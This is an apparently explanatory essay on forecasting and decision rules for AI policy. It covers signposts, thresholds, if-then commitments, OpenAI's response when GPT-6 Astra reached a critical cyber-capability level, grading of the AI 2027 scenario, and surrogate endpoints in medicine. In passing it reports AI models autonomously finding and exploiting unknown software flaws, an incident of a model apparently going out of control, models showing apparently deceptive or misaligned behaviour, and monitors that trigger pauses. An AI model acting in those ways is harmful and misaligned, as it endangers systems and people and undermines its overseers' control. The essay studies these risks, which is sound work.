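The best-known success is Royal Dutch/Shell's. Its planners saw that a political opening in the Soviet Union could bring cheap Soviet gas to Western Europe, so they identified people who might lead it, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell also avoided paying high prices for other oil companies, and after oil prices fell it bought reserves at half their earlier cost. But people remember the scenarios that came true, and one company's success doesn't show that the method usually works. Dewar and colleagues accept that nothing in the short term can prove that the method works, so they judge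 it by whether planners find it useful.

### Discarding indicators that fit every explanation

Intelligence analysts keep lists of *warning indicators*, signs they would expect to see if an enemy were preparing for war, such as troop movements or cancelled leave. Cynthia Grabo, who spent much of her career on such warnings for the US government, wrote a standard text on the subject. In their handbook of analytic techniques, Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson recommend rating how likely each indicator is under every hypothesis and discarding those that are about equally likely under all of them.

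For the audit claim, this means splitting the 0.60 chance that it is false into more specific alternatives. Suppose there is a 0.30 chance that audits are a formality and a 0.30 chance that they work but most of the danger comes from developers they don't cover. The table gives an illustrative probability of seeing each indicator by the end of 2030.

| Indicator | Audit claim true | Audits are a formality | Danger lies elsewhere |
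|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors deliver their reports every year | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| An AI system causes at least 1,000 deaths | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A developer restricts a model and cites an audit | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Developers outside the law take the lead | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The foundation can discard the first two. It might find the punctual reports encouraging, but they would arrive on time even if nobody acted on them.

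The other two work best together. If the answer to the restriction question is yes, the probability of the claim rises to 0.60 and the probability that audits are a formality falls to 0.10, so the main remaining alternative is that the danger lies elsewhere. If the answer is no, the probability that audits are a formality rises to 0.39, making it the most likely of the three explanations.

### A decision rule and where its thresholds come from

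The foundation now adopts a rule, again with invented numbers. It will put more effort into audits if the probability of the audit claim reaches 0.55, and move its effort elsewhere if the probability falls to 0.33. The probability would be 0.60 after a yes to the restriction question and 0.31 after a no, so either answer would change what the foundation does.

The thresholds should depend on how much harm being wrong would do. Suppose the foundation rates each action against making no change, in arbitrary units.

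| | Audit claim true | Audit claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Put more effort into audits | +9 | −11 |
| Carry on | 0 | 0 |
| Move effort elsewhere | −10 | +5 |

If p is the probability that the claim is true, more effort has an expected value of 9p − 11(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 11 / (11 + 9), or 0.55. Moving elsewhere has an expected value of 5(1 − p) − 10p, which is positive when p is below 5 / (5 + 10), or 0.33. Between the two thresholds, carrying on is best.

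The thresholds differ because changing course in either direction involves some loss. If the loss from wrongly expanding the campaign were 27 units instead of 11, perhaps because it would use up the foundation's goodwill with legislators, the upper threshold would rise to 0.75. A yes to the restriction question would then not be enough to justify expanding the campaign.

The same table gives the value of the answer. Expanding after a yes is worth 1.0 unit on average, and moving elsewhere after a no is worth about 0.29. The chance of a yes is 0.30, so the answer is worth 0.30 × 1.0 + 0.70 × 0.29, or about 0.5 units. This differs from the value of information used earlier to compare crux questions, which measures how much beliefs change, whether or not anyone would act on them.

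### False alarms, missed warnings and waiting

A signpost can fail by appearing when the claim is false (a false alarm) or by not appearing when the claim is true (a missed warning). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. For example, if the foundation counted any delay that a developer blames on an audit, it would probably get more false alarms but miss fewer warnings than if it counted only the withdrawal of a model for six months.

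| What counts as a yes | False alarm rate | Missed warning rate | Claim after a yes | Claim after a no | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any delay | 45% | 35% | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| The restriction question | 20% | 55% | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Withdrawal for six months | 3% | 85% | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| The restriction question with wording errors | 24% | 58.5% | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0 |

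If any delay counts as a yes, false alarms will be so common that a yes would never justify more effort. A yes that requires a six-month withdrawal would be very persuasive, but it would rarely happen, and a no would be too weak as evidence to justify leaving.

The last row uses the error rates from the earlier example of imperfect resolution criteria. Those errors only made the question half as informative, but they remove all of its value for this decision, because 0.54 and 0.34 both fall just inside the range where the foundation carries on.

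Waiting for more evidence also has a downside. Suppose the claim's probability has reached 0.60, and expanding now has an expected gain of 1.0. The foundation could instead wait a year for the answer to a second, unrelated question that is just as informative as the first. If the delay did no harm, waiting would have an expected gain of 1.55, because the foundation would expand only after another yes. But if the delay reduced the gain from a successful campaign from 9 units to less than about 7, expanding now would be better.

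When nobody can estimate these costs, Dewar and colleagues suggest a simpler check. Planners ask how soon the assumption might fail, whether they would get advance warning, and how long their response would take. If the warning would leave enough time to respond, they can wait for it. Otherwise, they should consider acting now. Congress might replace state audit laws within months of a committee vote, while a coalition to defend them could take a year to build, so the foundation should start building it before the vote.

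### When a plan has to be replaced

A policy can be right for several years and then stop being good enough. Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues designed *adaptive pathways* for this situation in 2013, with Dutch water management in mind. A dike that protects a town today will stop protecting it if the sea rises above a certain level. Planners identify that level, list the measures that could take over, and check that what they build now doesn't rule any of them out.

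Annual audits may have a limit of this kind. If developers replace their best models every two or three months, most models will be released and superseded between audits. The foundation could therefore plan to switch from annual audits to permanent inspectors once the largest developers average less than four months between major releases.

If a new law takes two years to pass and another year to put into practice, the foundation would have to start about three years before releases become that frequent. This switch point is separate from the decision rule, because the foundation might need to change course even if the evidence had favored annual audits until then.

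### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

Most triggers in AI policy so far concern what models can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the researchers' direction, recommends that decision-makers set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans. For example, people who assume that AGI is far off should revise their plans if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Before anyone could use these triggers, both would need resolution criteria, especially a definition of "substantially".

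Sarma and colleagues also caution against tripwires that automatically trigger a response. AI systems have passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, but policy did not change dramatically after any of these events. The researchers think this is partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and the right response depends on circumstances. That may be true, but governments had not promised to do anything when a model passed an examination, so these events don't show what a promise would have achieved.

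In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to guide someone without relevant expertise through making a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success (he suggests more than 10 per cent). The developer could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get this help from it, and would have to store it securely enough that terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal it.

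People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still accept the same commitment, because those who expect the model soon expect the commitment to bring safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

Nobody can test this tripwire directly, because that would mean letting people build the weapon. Developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology, and treat a poor result as evidence that the model is far from the tripwire. A good result is ambiguous, so Karnofsky suggests a buffer, with the safeguards required once the tests indicate that the capability is near. The buffer leads to more false alarms but fewer missed warnings.

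### What happened when GPT-6 Astra reached a threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards they require. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

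On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, which it had concluded the night before. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company began monitoring all uses of Astra in which the model could act as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. The company acted on a possibility without waiting for proof, which is how a buffer should work.

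Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark about exploiting known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a further test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It also judged the safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber capabilities limited at first to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the launch, is dated 3 September.

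The threshold clearly changed some of what OpenAI did, but it is hard to say how much. The company had also paused some training for two weeks, but it attributes the pause mainly to the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a different model. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

The rule had changed since 2024. The Carnegie Endowment essay quotes the version in force that year, which let OpenAI continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or below. Astra might have passed that test too, if the safeguards were as good as OpenAI believed. But OpenAI set the threshold, tested the model, judged the safeguards and stood to gain from the release.

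Like the accident question, the finding is also much better evidence about the level of danger than about whether audits would help.

### Why warnings go unused

Some signposts resolve too late to give useful warning. The restriction question could resolve yes in any month from January 2028, but it can't resolve no until the end of 2030. The foundation can act sooner by watching the forecast. If nothing else has changed its view of the audit claim, its probability for the claim will reach 0.55 when the forecast chance of a yes rises to about 0.83, and fall to 0.33 when that chance drops to about 0.05. For AI capabilities, Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if the largest changes come in the late 2020s, and they recommend tracking several indicators continuously.

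A timely warning is useless if nobody has the job of responding to it. Grabo insisted that analysts have not given a warning until a policymaker has received and understood it. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to name who will monitor each signpost, possibly another organisation with better access.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes unusually clear rules for responding to the company's own monitors. When a monitor reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

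Responsibility for decisions about whole models is less clear. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release, but says only that the company's judgements "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has still acted on warnings about whole models, for example by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, the company stopped training for 11 days after the incident of 20 September.

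The last problem is that people move the threshold as the evidence approaches it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework, 11 days after it said Astra might be Critical. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes an earlier revision that let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase. Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause is another example.

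The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* takes the complaint further by imagining that companies had committed in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed apparently deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this or come close, so companies should pause now as if they had made the promise. The argument has some force, because people easily get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But nobody made that commitment, and someone choosing thresholds after the fact can pick ones that models have already crossed.

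Some changes to a threshold are improvements. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then getting attention could look ill-conceived within another year or two, and keeping a useless test protects nobody. Escape clauses can also be reasonable if one developer's restraint would only let a more careless developer take the lead. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company changed a rule because it had learned something or because the rule had become inconvenient.

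The foundation can make this easier to judge in its own case. It could publish its thresholds of 0.55 and 0.33 with the costs behind them, and allow changes only if someone who doesn't work on audits approves them. After any change, it should also report what the old rule would have required. If it raised the upper threshold to 0.65 in 2029 and the signpost resolved yes the next year, anyone could see that it hadn't increased its effort when the original rule required it to, and could ask which of its costs had changed.

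## Revising the conclusion when predictions resolve

Suppose 2030 ends without any developer restricting a model because of an audit. The foundation should then lower its probability for the audit claim from 0.40 to 0.31 and, under its own rule, move its effort elsewhere. Someone who has spent five years campaigning for audits could easily object that this result was always likely, because developers would fix any faults before the auditor arrived.

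### Fixing the likelihoods before the answer

That objection amounts to changing an estimate after the outcome is known. If the campaigner lowers the chance of a yes when the claim is true from 0.45 to 0.25, and leaves the chance of a yes when it is false at 0.20, the likelihood ratio for a no is 0.75 / 0.80, or 0.94. The probability of the claim then falls only to 0.38, and the foundation carries on.

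With the new number, though, a yes would have raised the claim's probability only to 0.45. The campaigner probably wouldn't have called a yes weak evidence, which is a good reason to reject the change. The foundation can avoid this argument by recording and dating its starting probability, both likelihoods and the reasons for them before the question opens. If it later learns that developers did repair faults just before each audit, it can treat that as new evidence, with its own likelihoods.

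The foundation also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the forecast chance of a yes has climbed to 0.83, the foundation's probability for the claim has already risen to 0.55. When the prediction resolves yes, that probability should rise to 0.60. Multiplying the odds at 0.55 by the full ratio of 2.25 would give 0.73, which is too high because the 0.55 already reflects most of the evidence.

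### When two answers are partly the same evidence

As before, when two questions with the same likelihoods as the restriction question both resolve yes, the probability of the audit claim (H) rises to 0.77 if the questions are independent given H, meaning that they are related only through the claim. If the second question repeats the first, the probability rises only to 0.60.

Most real pairs are somewhere in between. Suppose a second question asks whether an audited developer will publicly report fixing a serious fault that an auditor found. As with the restriction question, the probability of a yes is 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.20 if it is false. After a yes to the restriction question, those probabilities become 0.80 and 0.60, so a second yes has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33.

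| Answers | Independent given H | Overlapping | Second repeats first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| One yes, one no | 0.51 | 0.43 | impossible |
| Both no | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Whether predictions are independent or overlapping can change a decision. If a failed campaign would be so harmful that the foundation needed a probability of at least 0.75 before expanding, two independent predictions that resolved yes would be enough, but two overlapping ones would not.

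Treating related answers as independent causes a larger error as the number of questions grows. Five yeses, treated as independent, would raise the claim's probability from 0.40 to 0.97. If all five came from one company withdrawing one model, the probability should rise only to 0.60, as it would after one yes. Before any of the questions resolve, it helps to group those that one event, one cause (such as firm enforcement) or one press release could settle together. For each later answer in a group, the foundation should ask how likely it was given the earlier ones.

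### Working out what went wrong

A surprising answer can have several explanations, and each calls for a different revision.

- **The forecast was wrong.** Forecasters gave the restriction question a 0.80 chance of a yes, and it resolved no. That is a reason to trust them a little less, but only a little, since well-calibrated forecasters miss one in five such questions.
- **The question missed its point.** An audit held a model back for three weeks, but the rules required 30 days. The forecasters' scores should stand, because they answered the question as written. The foundation should revise the audit claim using what actually happened.
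- **The link from the indicator to the claim was wrong.** A developer withdraws a model and cites an audit, but it turns out that auditors often hold up models over harmless paperwork errors. A yes is then more likely than 0.20 when the claim is false, so this answer and similar ones in future are weaker evidence.

People tend to blame a question when they dislike how it resolved. A list of near misses, written in advance like the one for the restriction question, makes it easier to check whether the complaint is fair.

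### The tournament's first results

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how hard it is to use resolved predictions to revise an answer to a long-range question. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and gives the probabilities the two groups had put on the AI results that occurred.

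| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

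Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result gives likelihood ratios of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four came from better language models, and two of the tests are in mathematics. If the results reflect a single surprise, the combined ratio is closer to 3.

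Whichever figure is right, it is evidence about the speed of AI progress, not the risk of extinction. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on that risk were near zero.

This could mean that skill at near-term forecasting is unrelated to judging long-run risk, but the resolved questions were also poorly suited to finding a connection. They covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology as well as AI. Experts made better forecasts than superforecasters on AI but not on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, experts expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

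Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. People who expect the world to stay much as it is do well on such questions, and much of the dispute over AI is about whether it will.

The two camps may also have expected similar events by 2025, since Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants made extreme forecasts only about the long range. If so, those events would provide little evidence about which camp was right, and the correlation would be near zero even if one camp understood the long-run risk much better.

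The results support pooling forecasts. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, but the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

### Grading AI 2027

The tournament's questions were mostly separate from one another. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is instead one connected story about AI development. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates coding and then AI research, and AI reaches superintelligence, all during 2027. The story has two endings, a race and a slowdown.

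In February 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. The method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly on track and how fast they are moving compared with the scenario, and then adjust the rest of the forecast by that speed. A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

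The scenario predicted that a leading company would earn $18 billion a year, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, was much slower than predicted. The scenario predicted a rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October, instead of by June as predicted.

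The AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It based this estimate on averages across categories of predictions, which ranged from 58 to 66 per cent depending on the method. The individual predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The group preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. That seems right, since those seven are far from independent of one another.

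At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the events predicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The grade later rose from 65 per cent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent in August, and Kokotajlo used about 75 per cent in his own forecast. But the team had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions from the list. Removing the slow SWE-bench result would tend to raise the grade, and removing compute, which had been mostly on pace, would tend to lower it. The 65 and 75 per cent figures therefore aren't quite comparable. Grading both the old and new lists would have shown how much of the rise came from faster progress.

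### When forecasters grade themselves

The forecasters also chose the categories, weights and baselines for grading their forecast, and some of those choices matter a lot. In the February grading, METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the team's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the team had published, which contained an error. Someone grading the published forecast would use 0.66, while someone testing the ideas behind it might prefer 1.04.

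Another example is *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up software research. After publishing the scenario, the team learned of a METR trial in which AI tools had slowed programmers down. It therefore lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025, which made the grade for uplift very low. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a newsletter that had assessed the scenario, a team member explained that the grade was low mostly because the team had changed its mind about the level of uplift, not about how fast it was growing.

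The group doesn't seem to have favored itself, since it preferred the lower average and kept the harsh uplift grade. A pace below 1 is also less of a failure because, although Kokotajlo and colleagues had thought 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, their median dates were somewhat later.

Outside checks are still limited. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) ranks the scenario among the most accurate of the forecasts he compared and says superforecasters underestimated progress most. But he quotes the team's figure of 70 to 90 per cent without recalculating it. He does check revenue. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

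The largest miss in the August grading shows why a failed prediction needs an explanation. The scenario had predicted that the public would pay much more attention to AI, but the survey the team used showed no increase. The team wondered whether it had picked a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader replied that the prediction itself was wrong. The reader argued that most people had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in or had dismissed it as hype, and that the team's impression came from people already interested in AI.

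One team member agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the survey over the team's impressions. They also relayed a different objection, that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI capabilities grow and so perhaps should not have counted towards the pace at all. The revision depends on the diagnosis, since a bad forecast lowers the grade, a bad measure needs replacing, and a measure with no link to the dates should have no weight.

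Revising the link between a prediction and a conclusion after seeing the evidence risks counting that evidence twice. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. The team also added that model's measured time horizon to its data, so the model may have shortened the forecast twice.

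### What the grade says about the scenario's strategy

The 2025 results can't favour either of AI 2027's endings. The race and the slowdown follow from the same events in 2025, so those events were equally likely under both (a likelihood ratio of 1). Someone who argues that developers should slow down because the scenario got 2025 mostly right is relying on a part of it that those results didn't test.

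Some of the strategic predictions can now be checked, and the results are mixed. In the scenario's section for mid-2026, China's government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to acquiring compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, says this doesn't seem to have happened. It also judges that OpenAI and Anthropic have not reached the level of security the scenario gave OpenBrain. The prediction of a gap of about six months between the best American and Chinese models was close, with one measure putting the gap at about four months.

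The scenario also gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while the real gap between the top American companies was roughly zero to two months. A company two months ahead has much less room to slow down safely than one nine months ahead. This error could matter more to a strategy than all the benchmark scores, but the 75 per cent pace figure doesn't reflect it.

Other strategic parts of a scenario can't be graded yet. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can check a claim that a model is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably has the aims its developers intended, until something goes wrong. Researchers may eventually find a way to measure alignment directly, but for now a scenario could predict every benchmark result correctly and still be wrong about whether the models are safe.

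The team also still disagrees about timing, despite the good grades. In August, the median dates for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was encouraged that separate extrapolations from uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date, and that the AI 2027 grade gave a similar one. But he chose the parameters for all three extrapolations, and the grade uses some of the same measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

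### Whether near accuracy earns trust on far questions

The case for trusting forecasters with accurate near-term predictions is that their distant forecasts rely on some of the same reasoning. AI 2027's expectations about coding agents and revenue could have failed badly, but mostly did not. People need some way to decide whose distant forecasts to take seriously, and a public track record seems a better guide than eloquence or job titles.

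The argument against revising a distant forecast when near-term predictions resolve is that the forecast also depends on steps those predictions don't test. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of existential risk from AI, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast policymakers see, don't come from a validated model or method. On this view, someone who predicts benchmarks very well may still have no reliable way to estimate the risk of extinction. The essay doesn't reject forecasting in general, and one of its writers advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel.

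A forecast can also be right about most of its parts and wrong overall. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI progress came close on company spending and the price of computing. But it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year when the real figure was about 200 per cent, according to a retrospective by Scott Alexander that a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. That error was enough to make the whole estimate wrong. Anyone who had graded only the model's spending and price forecasts would have trusted it too much.

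How much trust a good record earns depends on how likely the skill is to carry over. Suppose you start out equally inclined to believe two forecasters, and near-term results favour the first by 65 to 1. If skill on near questions certainly carries over, you should give the first forecaster's distant view about 98 per cent of the weight. If there is only a 0.20 chance that it does, and otherwise the record is irrelevant, the weight is

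0.20 × 0.985 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.60

So even an overwhelming near-term record raises your confidence only from 50 to 60 per cent. The 0.20 is invented, and nobody has good data on the real figure for AI.

The tournament questions that resolve in 2030 could provide some evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to examine whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over five to eight, and whether accurate medium-term forecasters have different views of long-run risk. If the early winners do no better than anyone else by 2030, near-term records deserve little weight even for forecasts eight years ahead. If they do better, the 0.20 should rise, though forecasts for 2100 would still require a large extrapolation.

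Some of the 2030 questions are closer to AI's effects on the world than benchmark scores are, such as those on the share of working-age people in the labour force and the share of the American economy that comes from software. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91). Even a yes would partly repeat the 2025 benchmark finding that AI progressed faster than superforecasters expected.

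Suppose the most accurate forecasters in 2030 give higher estimates of existential risk. This could mean they understand the danger better, or just that people who worry about AI also expected fast progress and AI did progress quickly. It would help to compare people who made similar forecasts of AI progress but different forecasts of how governments and companies would respond. Someone who expects AI to change abruptly past some level of ability could accept the whole forecasting record and still doubt that it applies beyond that level.

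For the audit claim, the foundation could build its own, more relevant record of forecasters' accuracy. Each year from 2028, it could ask forecasters what the Illinois audit reports will contain, such as how many developers exceeded their own risk thresholds and how many faults auditors found. The record would be short, with three rounds by the end of 2030, but it would show which forecasters had good judgement about audits, not just about AI progress.

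## When an indicator improves and the outcome does not

By 2031 the foundation could have three years of audit reports showing that developers fix more serious faults each year, yet the audits might still have raised the risk of catastrophe. Medical researchers know this problem well. Trials that track deaths are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure or tumour size, instead of the outcome patients care about.

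### The CAST trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, which can cause extra beats. These make the heart pump less blood and can turn into a lethal loss of rhythm, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains. Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that people with such irregular beats had almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the beats well. Although nobody had yet tested whether the drugs saved lives, the US drug regulator approved them for severe cases, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

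The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling heart-attack patients in June 1987. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the researchers first gave patients the drugs openly and randomised only those who responded. These patients then received either the drug or a placebo in a double-blind comparison. The indicator had therefore already improved in everyone who entered the comparison.

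In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide because too many were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final totals after an average of ten months of follow-up.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
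| **All deaths** | **63 (8.3%)** | **26 (3.5%)** |

The drugs encainide, taken by 432 patients, and flecainide, taken by 323, suppressed minor irregular heartbeats. But patients who took them were more than twice as likely to die of an irregular heartbeat as patients on placebo. The researchers could not explain why.

The trial of moricizine continued until 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing.

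Philosophers of medicine usually treat the case as a reason to trust trials over reasoning about how a drug ought to work. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* also reports Bennett Holman's view that the case shows how far drug companies' financial interests distorted the evidence, and that it doesn't settle which kind of evidence is better. Both readings apply to audits, because the argument for audits is mostly about how they should work, and many of the people making it want audits to succeed.

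### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice gave a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Under it, a measure is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatments affect the measure is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome.

Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Prentice wrote his criteria in terms of how often the outcome happens at each point in time, but in simplified form they are:

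P(T given S and Z) = P(T given S)

P(T given S) ≠ P(T)

The first condition is that once you know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment a patient received doesn't help you predict the outcome. This holds if the treatment's whole effect goes through the surrogate. The second condition is that the surrogate helps predict the outcome.

A correlation between surrogate and outcome satisfies only the second criterion, so, as Fleming and DeMets point out, it is not enough to make a surrogate valid. Extra beats predicted death, but if they had captured the drugs' whole effect, patients on the drugs would have died less often than those on placebo.

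Whether a measure meets the first criterion depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice thought some measure of blood pressure might work as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the number of faults developers fix might be a fair surrogate when comparing two kinds of audit, but a poor one when comparing audits with a licensing system.

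Prentice also shows how hard it is to define a good surrogate. Suppose researchers want to judge breast-cancer screening by how many women develop advanced cancer, instead of waiting to see how many die. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are hardly ever fatal, but narrow enough that women with advanced cancer face the same risk of dying whether or not they had been screened. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

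A count of the "serious faults" that AI developers fix depends on the definition of "serious". A narrow definition would leave out some dangerous faults. With a broad one, the count could rise because developers fixed many mild faults, even if they left the worst alone.

### Four ways to fail

Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a surrogate can fail. For audits, the table uses the number of serious faults developers fix afterward as the surrogate.

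| How the surrogate fails | In medicine | With audits |
|---|---|---|
| It is not on the causal path to the outcome | A drug prevents small tumours that would never have caused illness | Developers fix faults that could never have led to a catastrophe |
| The treatment affects only the path that the surrogate measures | A drug shrinks the main tumour but not the cancer that has spread | Developers fix released models, but the danger comes from models they use internally |
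| The treatment works by a path that the surrogate misses | A drug slows the spread of cancer without shrinking the main tumour | Developers repair faults before the auditor arrives |
| The treatment has effects of its own | A heart drug causes fatal irregular heartbeats | Safety researchers spend their time preparing documents for auditors |

The third failure makes a treatment look worse than it is, while the others usually make it look better. Fleming and DeMets consider the fourth the most important, because the harm can come from something nobody thought to measure.

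Their example of the first is a trial of finasteride, a drug that might prevent prostate cancer. About 30 per cent of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms, but fewer than 3 per cent develop a fatal form. The drug could therefore greatly reduce the number of cancers that biopsies find without saving any lives.

A surrogate can mislead even when the treatment works entirely through it. Researchers may underestimate the benefit if they measure the surrogate badly, or overestimate it if the improvement is too small or too brief to matter. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets worried that new HIV drugs greatly reduced the amount of virus in the blood, but only for a short time. The repairs that follow an audit may be just as short-lived if the developer replaces the model a few months later.

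### Checking a surrogate against many trials

Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's first criterion is hard to verify. A trial may find no effect beyond the surrogate because it had too few patients to detect one.

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and other statisticians developed a method that compares each treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome across many trials. If treatments that improve the surrogate more also reliably improve the outcome more, researchers can predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. For blood pressure to be useful in this way, treatments that lower it must also make patients live longer, because patients with low blood pressure might live longer for other reasons.

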